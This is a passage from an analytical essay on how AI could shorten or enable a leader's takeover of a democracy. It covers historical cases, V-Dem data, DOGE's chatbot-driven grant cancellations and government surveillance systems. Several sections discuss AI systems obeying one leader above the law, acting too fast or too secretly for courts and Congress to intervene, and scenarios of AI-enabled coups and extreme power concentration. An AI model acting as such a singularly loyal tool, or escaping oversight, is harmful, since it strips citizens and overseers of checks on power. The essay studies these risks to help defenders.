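In both countries, drafting and voting took days or weeks, so writing laws faster would have saved either leader little time. Filling posts and getting everyone else to obey took most of the time. Hitler had paramilitaries and a rush of volunteers to help with that, while Orbán mostly had to wait for officials' terms to end or change the law to end them early.

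### What made the fast takeovers fast

Several leaders in the table disabled a check on their power within a day, without AI. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on the night of 5 April 1992. Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in one evening, and El Salvador's new legislators dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general within hours of taking their seats.

In February 2021, Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's legislature, enough to remove judges with a two-thirds vote. Poland's Law and Justice party had a majority of only 235 of 460 seats, far short of what it needed to amend the constitution. It had to rely on ordinary statutes and appointments of doubtful legality, and for a time it refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings. In 2017 the president, an ally, vetoed two of its court bills after large protests. These obstacles didn't save the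 Tribunal, but they left the opposition able to win in 2023.

Emergencies helped leaders who lacked such majorities, or who wanted to move faster than ordinary procedure allowed. Hitler had the Reichstag fire, and Fujimori had a guerrilla war and an economic collapse. Saied invoked an emergency clause during a severe wave of Covid-19. Tunisia had never set up the constitutional court its 2014 constitution provided for, so no court had clear authority to rule on whether he had used the clause properly.

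Turkish authorities suspended 2,745 judges the day after the failed military coup of July 2016. They could not have investigated that many judges overnight, so they had presumably drawn up at least some of the names beforehand. German police likewise used existing lists when they began arresting Communists on the night of the Reichstag fire. An outside observer would have seen a purge that took a day, although the preparation had taken much longer.

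No leader can act this quickly without people to carry out the orders. Peru's military commanders publicly backed Fujimori, Tunisian troops blocked the gates of parliament, and Salvadoran police escorted the replacement judges to the supreme court. In May 1993 Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, tried to copy Fujimori. He dissolved congress and the highest courts as quickly as Fujimori had, but the Constitutional Court ruled against him and the army withdrew its support. Without an army to keep enforcing his decree, he was out of office within about a week.

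AI would therefore save relatively little time for leaders who have willing officials and either a supermajority or an emergency. It would matter much more to someone in Serrano's position, because it could replace people who refuse.

Defenders can see some of these conditions in advance, as they could with Orbán's majority. Salvadorans knew the election result 62 days before the new legislature took office. That was much more useful notice than a president's evening broadcast, though nobody could be certain in February what the legislators would do in May.

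### Durations and breakdown rates

Researchers use autocratization episodes to study what usually happens, since eight well-known cases cannot show this. An episode is a period of sustained decline in a country's democracy score, with a dated start and end. Most of the scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions.

Maerz and colleagues built a dataset of periods of democratic decline from V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode begins when the score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, if the total drop eventually reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stops falling for five years, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. The 0.01 threshold lets researchers date the start early, and the 0.10 threshold excludes most random fluctuation.

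Between 1900 and 2019, they find 96 episodes that began in democracies. Of the 84 with a known outcome, 65 (77 percent) ended in democratic breakdown, meaning that the country became an autocracy and either abolished multiparty elections, held an election that was not free and fair, or stayed autocratic for five years.

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, use the same episodes to separate two kinds of resilience. Democracies are good at avoiding a decline. One began in only 96 of the 4,374 country-years when it could have, though the yearly rate rose from 1.7 percent before 1993 to 2.7 percent afterwards. Democracies are much worse at stopping a decline once it has started. Strong courts and long experience of democracy correlate with both kinds of resilience, while economic development correlates only with avoiding a decline. These correlations don't show that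 strengthening a court in the middle of an episode would save a democracy.

The average completed episode lasted 4.74 years, counting only the years when the country was still a democracy. The yearly risk is perhaps more useful to someone running a warning system. Boese and colleagues count 451 years that democracies spent in episodes, and democracy survived 386 of them, which implies a breakdown rate of about 14 percent a year. If that rate were constant, 37 percent of declining democracies would break down within three years and 54 percent within five. The real rate surely varies, but by this calculation a substantial share of breakdowns would come well before the average duration had passed.

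These figures have two limitations for estimating how long an elected leader needs to complete a takeover. They mix takeovers by elected leaders with military coups, and Maerz and colleagues report at least one coup in more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown. The scores are also annual, so Hitler's 52 days from appointment to the Enabling Act and a takeover that lasted eleven months could each appear as a single year's drop.

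More recent counts also show high rates of breakdown. In a January 2025 policy brief, the V-Dem Institute counts 49 episodes of decline since 1994 that began in democracies and have a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 41 of them, or 84 percent. Nord, Altman and colleagues list 44 countries in decline in 2025, of which 28 began as democracies. Democracy has already broken down in 15 of those 28, or 54 percent. That share is lower, but these episodes are unfinished, and researchers identified eight of the 13 remaining democracies as declining only in the past two years.

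By their measure, democracy in the United States fell as far in one year of President Trump's second term as Hungary's did in more than four years under Orbán. The same fall took eight years in Serbia and about a decade in India and Turkey. Since 2000, only six countries have had larger one-year drops, five of them in military coups and the sixth in Tunisia's self-coup.

The American drop measures how much the experts' ratings changed, not how close the country was to consolidation. The experts rate elections only in election years, so the election ratings in the 2025 score come from the 2024 vote. Nord, Altman and colleagues call that vote free and fair, and they still classify the United States as a democracy. A country that starts with a high score can fall a long way and still hold elections that could remove its leader.

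### Reversals, and Orbán's defeat

Breakdown is often not permanent. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) find 98 declines between 1900 and 2022 that were followed within five years by a substantial recovery. Later work calls these U-turns. They make up 48 percent of all finished episodes, and almost 70 percent (32 of 46) since the mid-1990s. Nord (2025) updates the total to 102 U-turns in 198 episodes.

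Roughly four-fifths of declining democracies break down, and half or more of declines reverse. Both figures can be true because a democracy can break down and later recover. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 included a breakdown before the recovery. The U-turn figures also include countries that were autocracies from the start and later returned to roughly their old level, so a reversal doesn't always bring democracy back.

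Some of the recoveries are less impressive than they sound. Many of the earlier ones happened in European countries that Allied armies freed from Nazi occupation, so they are weak evidence of how well courts or voters can resist their own leader. Tunisia counted as a recovery for a while because elections resumed after Saied's self-coup, although Nord, Altman and colleagues say he designed them to legitimise his rule and most parties boycotted them. They call this a "technical" U-turn. Zambia restored democracy after its 2021 election but then slipped back into the grey zone between democracy and autocracy.

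The recovery rate is much lower if a country must regain its original quality of democracy to count as recovered. Somer and McCoy count 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, and only four that regained that quality: Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka. Only Sri Lanka has sustained its recovery for more than five years. Poland's place on the list is questionable because Nord, Altman and colleagues still score it below its 2015 level. Its new government took office in December 2023 but found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo.

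Recoveries have mostly come early. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues find that the average turnaround begins about five years after the decline starts. The published version of their study, quoted in Jezebel's *Study*, puts the average length of a whole U-turn, from decline through recovery, at eight years. The V-Dem Institute concludes that defenders need to act within one electoral cycle. It found no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that broke down and then returned to its previous level after more than a decade of decline, and it called reversal after ten years "close to impossible".

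Hungary is now a test of that conclusion. Orbán won four elections in a row from 2010, then lost in April 2026. Elections could evidently still remove him, even though V-Dem had classified Hungary as an autocracy for eight years and it would have been reasonable to call his rule consolidated after his fourth win, in 2022. A long hold on power doesn't necessarily mean that a leader's rule is consolidated, nor does a researcher's judgement that democracy has broken down.

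The Institute's claim is about restoring the old level of democracy, so Orbán's defeat does not yet refute it. His successors will first have to deal with the laws and appointments he left behind, and Poland's experience suggests this could take years. But his defeat does show that defenders should be slow to declare a case lost. If observers had done so in 2018, they might have stopped protecting the elections that removed him eight years later.

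Peru is a similar case. Fujimori controlled the courts and had rewritten the constitution, but his government collapsed in 2000, a few months after he claimed a third term, when a leaked video showed his intelligence chief bribing a legislator. Both leaders had kept some form of competitive election, which left a way for them to lose power. Germany's law of July 1933 had removed that possibility by banning every party except the Nazis.

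### How far to trust the dates

Researchers date the start of an episode only after the decline has become large. V-Dem first listed Croatia as a declining country in the 2025 data and dated its decline from 2012. It dated Cambodia's from 2015. Nobody watching Croatia's scores in 2013 could have known that a slight dip was part of an episode. Counting from the back-dated start therefore exaggerates how long defenders had to respond, because for part of that time there was no sign they could reasonably have acted on.

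The end of an episode is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that the autocrat succeeded or that the attempt failed. Russia and Turkey have left the list because their leaders finished building stable autocracies. South Korea left it after defeating the attempt at martial law.

Experts also disagree about which episodes include a breakdown. Maerz and colleagues compared the 65 episodes in which they recorded one with three older datasets. The two datasets with longer coverage recorded a breakdown in only 26 and 30 of those episodes, and the third, which covers only 1946 to 2008, recorded one in 11. Differences in coverage and definitions explain some of the mismatch, but it is large enough that any average duration is only a rough estimate.

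The choice of cases also distorts the picture. People write far more books about Hitler and Orbán than about leaders who tested a limit and then backed down. Kaufman (2025) observes that scholars have discussed the causes of backsliding at length but said relatively little about what makes democracies resilient to it. A table of famous takeovers will tend to make takeover attempts look more likely to succeed than they are. The effect on speed is harder to guess, because the table leaves out quick failures such as Serrano's as well as slow declines that never became notorious.

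The episode datasets correct some of this because they apply one rule to every country. They still miss attempts that collapse before a yearly score moves much, which are the ones defenders responded to fastest. A planner can use the averages with some caution for slow takeovers, but the dated cases are a better guide to fast ones. In some of those cases, defenders had weeks, or a single night, to respond.

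## Which delays AI can shorten

Hitler and Orbán spent far more time filling posts and securing obedience than writing laws, so AI could save a leader months at some stages of a takeover and almost no time at others. It could also change how many people the leader needs and how much outsiders can see.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture Rozenshtein gave in October 2025, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the US presidency. AI could make emergencies more frequent, let the government enforce nearly every law against everyone, and flood public debate with official messages. It could also keep fast military decisions secret and carry the president's preferences into decisions at every level of government. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks tools that exist now or will within a few years are enough for all five. He also expected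 AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest. AI systems were proving major theorems within a year of the lecture, so the technology is probably not the weakest part of his forecast.

### Finding a legal basis

A leader without a majority can't pass new laws, but she may be able to use an old one. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed during the First World War. Software could search a whole statute book for such dormant powers in an afternoon, and might save the week or two that the lawyers' questions took in the radio case.

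Saving two weeks makes little difference to a takeover that takes years. The leader may benefit more from being able to search the law with AI instead of asking the ministry's lawyers, who might object and would leave a memorandum. A parliament could run the same search and repeal the laws it finds, but it would first have to agree to do so.

Emergencies offer another legal basis, and several of the fast takeovers relied on an emergency. Rozenshtein expects AI to make emergencies more common, because foreign attackers could use it against power grids, banks or water systems. In his example, the crisis passes within 48 hours, but the government keeps the network surveillance and payment screening it set up in response. US courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, and the president's own AI systems might soon judge what counts as an emergency. Nobody knows how often such attacks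 will happen, but any increase would give leaders more opportunities like those Fujimori and Saied used.

### Screening officials and replacing them

AI could shorten the preparation for a mass purge like Turkey's in 2016. Rozenshtein points out that the US government manages its email systems centrally and that federal employees have few privacy rights at work. He argues that software that can rate whether someone's job is essential could also rate that person's tone or loyalty. The ratings might work even if they were inaccurate, since officials who know that software scans their messages may stop voicing objections.

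But identifying disloyal officials doesn't remove those whose jobs the law protects. AI gets around that protection only where software can do the official's work. A ministry could leave its licensing manager in her post and have software process the applications. She would have no dismissal to challenge in court and could no longer delay the licences.

Automation might also let leaders avoid a drawback of hiring loyalists, who may be worse at the job than the people they replace. If the software works, a leader doesn't have to choose between competence and obedience.

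### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein considers direct control over agencies' decisions the most dramatic of his mechanisms. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the US constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether this lets her fire people. Rozenshtein thinks the real constraint has always been practical, because a president has time for perhaps twenty or thirty issues and nearly three million employees settle the rest, often without knowing what she would want.

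He imagines a model that learns a president's preferences from her campaign speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would run their memos, agendas and recommendations through it. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label that she had never thought about. White House staff would occasionally show her a sample of its decisions and use her reactions to correct the model.

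Goldsmith and Rozenshtein, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two ways to use such a model. Officials might have to consult it as an "oracle" before adopting any policy, or AI might decide individual cases, such as benefit claims and asylum applications. Rozenshtein guesses that such decisions make up 99 percent of the executive branch's work by volume. He thinks an asylum-scoring system would be easy enough to build, and a president could make it stricter or more lenient at will. Changing asylum practice across a country currently requires writing guidance, training officers in it and correcting those who misread it. With automated scoring, the implementation lag could shrink to the time it takes to change a setting.

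The law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts that a model could reliably predict what a president would want. His example is a second US military strike on a boat in September 2025, which President Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and that neither a human nor an AI adviser could be sure of getting such a case right. But he expects the model to matter most in obscure decisions far from the White House, where it only has to guess better than officials do now. He adds that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big change.

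Goldsmith also suggests that a sensible president would want some models to learn from an expert cabinet secretary instead of from her. Rozenshtein thinks this would still strengthen the president's control. But a would-be autocrat would then have at least one more person to persuade, because a defence secretary whose judgement shapes the military's model could refuse to go along.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects a president to benefit more from receiving information from below than from passing her preferences down. DiNapoli imagines a single system in the Oval Office, with separate AI agents that read classified and unclassified data for each department or task. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. Constitutional privacy rights and the law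 on presidential records would still apply, and Congress could attach conditions to the system's funding.

DiNapoli is writing about crisis advice rather than takeovers, but a leader who could see what every agency was doing would also find out sooner that a manager had given her order the lowest priority. However, he warns that AI that flatters its user could create an echo chamber around the president. Serrano badly needed to know whether Guatemala's army would support him, and a flattering adviser of any kind would have been little help.

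### Enforcement, messaging and secret operations

Governments have more laws than they can enforce, so prosecutors and inspectors must choose their cases. Legislators set harsh penalties partly because they expect most minor offenders to escape them. Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders a system that finds every visa overstay and starts enforcement against each one. Courts might accept this because it treats identical violations identically, but the total punishment would far exceed what the legislators intended.

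An aspiring autocrat would probably prefer to detect everything and punish selectively. Suppose almost every newspaper and opposition donor has broken some tax or registration rule. A government that can find all the violations can choose to prosecute only its critics, each for a real offence. To detect the bias, an outside observer would have to compare the prosecutions with the cases the government dropped, which are much harder to see.

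Public messaging affects the defenders' timetable more than the leader's. The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech does not restrict what the government itself says, and until now staff and money have limited how much it could say. In Rozenshtein's scenario of a presidential scandal in 2027, a parent in Ohio sees posts about how a congressional investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, sees posts about partisan witch hunts. Such messages would not help the president carry out an order sooner, but they could lengthen the response chain by making it harder for defenders to agree on what is happening. Rozenshtein gives no evidence that they would persuade people, and people who see too many might just learn to ignore the government.

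In one national security example, a foreign AI system probes the US electrical grid at 3:47 a.m., and within about three minutes a US military system responds by disrupting the attacker's networks. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at 7:30, and the leaders of Congress later that day from CNN. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI inside official secrecy. In this example, neither Congress nor the courts could have intervened in time, but the president had no part in the decision either. Systems that act this fast can escape oversight without giving the leader more personal control.

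### Obedience and singular loyalty

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four risks of executive-branch AI, meaning AI systems that advise, decide or act for a government's ministries, police or armed forces. One is less resistance to unlawful orders. Human subordinates may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them if they do, because a later president could prosecute them if they don't, or because they find the order repugnant. AI systems have none of these motives by default.

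Executive-branch AI would also expose fewer scandals than human staff do. Conscientious insiders helped to reveal the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but engineers will have to design government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. The third risk is that an agency could finish acting before a court can stop it. The fourth is that victims may not be able to tell who harmed them. People can usually check whether someone is a federal officer, but an AI system could hack a rival politician without revealing who controls it.

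In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI could end that dependence if it had singular loyalty, meaning it obeyed one person or office above the law and other authorities.

O'Keefe and colleagues see every reason to expect obedient systems unless the law requires something else. Davidson and colleagues are a little more optimistic about what would happen without such a requirement, because they expect public scrutiny to create pressure for military and government systems that follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions. But they think leaders could still get obedient systems. A president benefits from loyal systems whether or not she ever means to seize power, so she may push for them long before anyone has reason to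 suspect her. A war or pandemic could also lead to a rushed deployment with little oversight.

Designers may also not know how they want an AI system to behave. In one of the Forethought scenarios, the military buys robots that have learned to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which the robots should obey when the two conflict. Even a robot that put the law first could make mistakes, because AI systems usually know less about their situation than people do and are easier to fool. For example, a robot ordered to keep people out of parliament might have only its commander's description of who they are.

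A backsliding leader would also gain from cheap AI labour. Large-scale surveillance and censorship have needed many people to listen, read and decide. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system, if the systems used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Working around the clock, a copy that thought ten times as fast as a person would do about 30 days of human thinking in a day. With loyal AI systems, a government could watch, censor and harass far more opponents than it can now. Davidson and colleagues argue that this growth in state power could eventually lead to an executive coup, even if the armed forces never used AI.

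This argument depends on much stronger AI than Rozenshtein's does. It concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence, while software that scores asylum claims doesn't need that level of ability. Someone could reasonably worry about the scoring software and still doubt that a leader will soon be able to do without an army.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point from officials to citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits would have less to fear from a general strike, which is one of the last resorts defenders have left once courts and elections have failed.

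### One order in two agencies

Suppose the president from the radio case is again nine months from an election. She orders the charities regulator to review all 12,000 registered charities and freeze the bank accounts of any that engage in "political activity". About one in ten meets the regulator's definition. Each examiner spends six hours of every working day on the files. The figures in the table are invented.

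| Step | Agency staffed by people | Automated agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and instructions | 14 days, with four lawyers | 3 hours, with one official to approve the text |
| Preparing the review | 28 days to reassign and brief 60 examiners | 4 hours, with two engineers |
| Reviewing the files | 140 days, at three hours a file | 2 hours, with 100 copies that each take a minute a file |
| Freezing the accounts | 60 a week while the review continues | 1 hour for all 1,200 |
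| Total | 182 days | 10 hours |

In the agency staffed by people, the first 60 charities lose access to their money on day 49. One of them sues, and a judge hears the case a week later, before the second batch goes out. If she halts the programme, she protects 95 percent of the charities whose money the regulator would have frozen.

The automated agency freezes all 1,200 accounts on the first day. By the time a judge hears the case, those charities have all gone a week without money, and some can't pay their lawyers. It is too late for her to prevent the harm, so she can only order the regulator to reverse it and depend on the regulator to comply. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that remedies after the fact are harder to secure, especially against the US federal government.

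The ten-hour total depends on banks accepting the instructions automatically. If bank staff took three days to check them, the total would rise to 82 hours, and a charity that heard about the order might reach a judge first. Once software handles most of the steps, the remaining human steps account for nearly all of the delay.

### Speed, headcount and visibility

The automated regulator acted faster, needed fewer people and gave outsiders fewer signs of what it was doing. Each of these effects can occur without the others, and they help different leaders, but warnings about AI and takeovers often treat them as one.

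Speed helps a leader who already has willing officials and must act before a court rules or an election is held. It helps less when officials or soldiers refuse to cooperate, as Serrano's did. If his forces had obeyed him regardless, he might have stayed in power even if every step had taken twice as long. Needing fewer people to cooperate can therefore let a takeover succeed that would otherwise have failed, even if it happens no faster.

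A takeover with fewer visible signs can leave defenders without warning even if it takes as long as before. Suppose the automated regulator prepares its list on the first day, but the president holds it back until day 182, when human examiners would have finished. The election on day 270 would complete her consolidation, because the frozen charities include the groups that train poll watchers. Defenders need 100 days to win a lawsuit, defeat an appeal and get the money released.

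In the agency staffed by people, an examiner tells a newspaper about the order on day 21, so the warning margin is 270 − 21 − 100 = 149 days. In the automated agency, nobody leaks the order, and the first visible sign is the freeze on day 182. The margin is then 270 − 182 − 100 = −12 days, which means the defenders finish twelve days after the election, even though the takeover lasts 270 days in both cases.

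Defenders can lose more time after the damage appears if whoever caused it has hidden their role. If the poll watchers' computers also failed that week, defenders might spend a month establishing whether the government was responsible.

Automation can sometimes make a takeover easier to see. When 1,200 accounts freeze in one morning, fewer people will believe it's routine regulation than when 60 freeze in a week. The engineers could still disclose what they know. Software can also keep a fuller record of who ordered what than a ministry's files do, if the law requires such records and a court can obtain them. Without such requirements, a leader who controls the system can probably keep the preparations more secret than 60 examiners would.

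### An estimate of the extreme outcome

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates the likelihood of a far more extreme result than the capture of one state. The essay, written under a username and carried by Forethought's newsletter in November, gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

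More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government as a partner account for only about 8 percent of the risk, mainly because the home government could notice the company's growing power and stop it.

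These figures combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The 23 percent assumes that both conditions hold. Someone who thought there was an even chance of that should count this scenario as a risk of about 11.5 percent, plus whatever risk remains if they don't. The 23 percent also doesn't measure how often elected leaders will dismantle democracy in a single country. Hitler's Germany in July 1933, for example, would not have met the definition. The estimate does give some reason to watch heads of government at least as closely as AI companies.

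### Whether an obedient bureaucracy serves voters

Goldsmith objects to Rozenshtein that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and asks why anyone should speak of dictatorship if an elected president uses AI that stays within the law. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control officials. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out her programme more effectively has real benefits, and some of them want AI to have an expansive role in government. Rozenshtein himself expects faster services and less bias.

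He answers that engineers do not yet know how to make AI follow the law reliably, and that Congress may lack the will to require it. He adds that policy could swing sharply from one president to the next, and suggests that people ask how they would feel if the other party's president had the same power. He also doubts that a president alone represents voters' wishes better than a balance between the president, Congress and career officials does.

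The objection is strongest when the president is keeping a lawful campaign promise. If she campaigned on shorter waits for disability benefits, it is hard to see what voters gain from a slow office. The objection is weaker for the oracle's guesses about broadband or food labels, because voters can hardly have chosen a policy that the president herself never considered.

The argument for speed is weaker still for the charities order. A government can be responsive to voters even if it has to publish the legal basis for a mass freeze and wait for a judge's approval before the freeze takes effect. Some lawful operations, such as tax raids, need secrecy, but a court can approve those in private. Voters who want their government to work faster have no obvious interest in one that can act unlawfully without anyone refusing to take part or finding out.

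Goldsmith is also very sceptical that the US government is competent to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes that it couldn't build it at full scale, and that AI enthusiasts, himself included, tend to forget the practical obstacles. He thinks individual kinds of casework, such as asylum decisions, would be easier to automate.

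## What governments have done with AI so far, and what still takes time

The US government's own records allow a partial check on Goldsmith's doubts about its competence. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, collects agencies' descriptions of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory, published in full in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. That is about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

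### What the federal inventory counts

Many of the entries describe software that nobody uses yet. Press reports, including the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), put the number deployed or in pilot at 1,818. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the register from OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilot, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 entries with no stage given. The deployed systems, the pilots and those 338 add up to exactly 1,818, so the press figure seems to include the entries with no stage as active systems. Agencies clearly report regular use for only 29 percent of the list.

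The growth figures depend on the 2024 baseline and on what agencies choose to report. Brookings reports a one-year rise of 69 percent in AI use cases, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105 percent because it starts from a lower 2024 total. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to broader reporting and not to a major change in use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the 69 percent figure to about 51 percent.

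The inventory leaves out much of the information a warning system would most need. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security uses are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require separate entries for commercial off-the-shelf products unless the use is high-impact. The inventory also goes out of date quickly. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but that its head of AI said in August it had approved 139. The new ones will appear in the next annual inventory.

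Agencies classed 445 entries as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. They must report how they test these systems and how people can appeal. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445. They left the question blank for about 70 percent, though some of those systems may still have a process.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is extremely narrow. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 visa files by risk and an officer has time to open only the top 50. The ranking determines whom the government investigates, but the program is arguably not the principal basis for any decision, because the officer decides those 50 cases herself.

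A few entries resemble an early version of the presidential model that Rozenshtein imagines. The Administration for Children and Families, a federal agency, has two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. An OMB official has suggested using AI to check that agencies' work is consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". A president is entitled to know whether agencies follow her lawful orders. The entries don't show whether the tools made anyone comply sooner.

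### What DOGE did with AI and without it

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk informally led in early 2025, is the best-known attempt to change the US government quickly with the help of AI. The inventory does not cover its work. Most of what DOGE did in its first weeks did not depend on AI. *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) recounts that DOGE tried to take over the Treasury's payment system, effectively disbanded the foreign aid agency USAID, and sent young engineers to take control of agencies' computers. These actions required the president's backing, access to the systems and the power to dismiss people.

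Salvaggio still calls this an AI coup, because he thinks AI supplied the excuse. In his view, the software only had to look like a plausible replacement for officials until they were gone. AI could speed up a takeover this way even if it didn't work at all, but Salvaggio was writing in February 2025, and much of his essay is prediction. That September, *AI in Government*, an essay by Schneier and Sanders on Schneier on Security, reported little money saved and few successful examples of automation. DOGE also had an AI tool that it hoped would help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

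The fullest evidence about DOGE's use of AI comes from a lawsuit over research grants. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the NEH normally awards a grant. Outside experts review the proposal, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides.

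DOGE employees instead relied heavily on ChatGPT to explain why a grant counted as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), according to a summary on the SDNY Blog. The judge criticised their instructions to ChatGPT as ill-defined and lacking context, the Miami Herald reports. The works labelled DEI included *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of fiction by Soviet Jewish writers.

ChatGPT probably saved DOGE very little time, and a team without AI could have cancelled the same grants in the same month. Reading 1,400 short descriptions at five minutes each takes about 117 hours, or a week's work for three people. DOGE saved much more time by departing from the NEH's usual review and by making decisions that Congress had given to the NEH's chair.

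The court took far longer. McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations later in 2025. In the final ruling on 7 May 2026, 399 days after the last notices, McMahon held that they violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor who says her grant required her to take a year's leave from her university, should have finished her grant year a week before that ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that an agency using AI could finish acting before a court stops it, as the NEH did when it cancelled the grants using a chatbot and a batch of letters.

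Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to Collins (2026), *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The software also left spreadsheets with DEI ratings for the grants as evidence. The court released these in March 2026, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs.

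Courts did not stop everything DOGE did. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let its staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. When McMahon ruled, the scholarly groups in the humanities case were still appealing over the NEH offices and programmes the government had closed.

The administration defended the grant cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. The Washington Examiner article agrees with Trump that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, but raises concerns about how fast he is automating it. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, argues that the administration is discarding even basic safeguards. Schneier and Sanders think that a different administration could have used the same technology to shorten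 the wait for disability benefits. McMahon accepted that a new government may change its funding priorities, as long as it does not use them to suppress ideas it dislikes.

### Six systems for watching people

Cancelling grants hurts critics, but a leader who wants to stay in power also needs to know who is organising against her. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments have used to monitor or target people. The researchers required credible evidence that each system used machine learning or similar methods and dealt with surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They also sought a range of political regimes and enough public documentation in English. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state.

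Three of the systems come from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies American police, businesses and neighbourhoods with cameras that read licence plates. British police use vans with live facial recognition, and Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, software that looked for welfare fraud. The others are Israel's Lavender, which identified suspected militants in Gaza, a police platform that monitors Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region, and Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro.

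Features that help authoritarian practices have appeared in both democracies and autocracies. They did not require advanced AI, so someone monitoring only the most capable models would have missed the following two cases. In Xinjiang, police collected huge amounts of data with cameras and sensors but used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, and by 2022 police had used it to find and detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

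Some human checks were mostly a formality. The Israeli military says that analysts verify Lavender's targets against legal criteria, but investigative reports describe analysts who spent 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to confirm that he was male. A human reviewer delays an order only if she actually examines it. Checks did work in Amsterdam, where audits found that SlimmeCheck was biased and officials ended the project after their own data showed that it did worse than the existing method.

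Sania and colleagues found that a scattered system can escape oversight, even though it might seem harder for a leader to command than a central one because she must persuade more people. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Their owners have shared data informally with police, which has given federal agencies a way around state laws. Officers must record why they search the data, but they often give reasons too vague to audit. The network has no single owner whom a court could order to switch it off.

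That finding rests mainly on the one American network. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it to later research, so their six cases can't show how often such systems lead to abuse. They also didn't measure whether AI made anything happen sooner.

### False alarms and threshold whiplash

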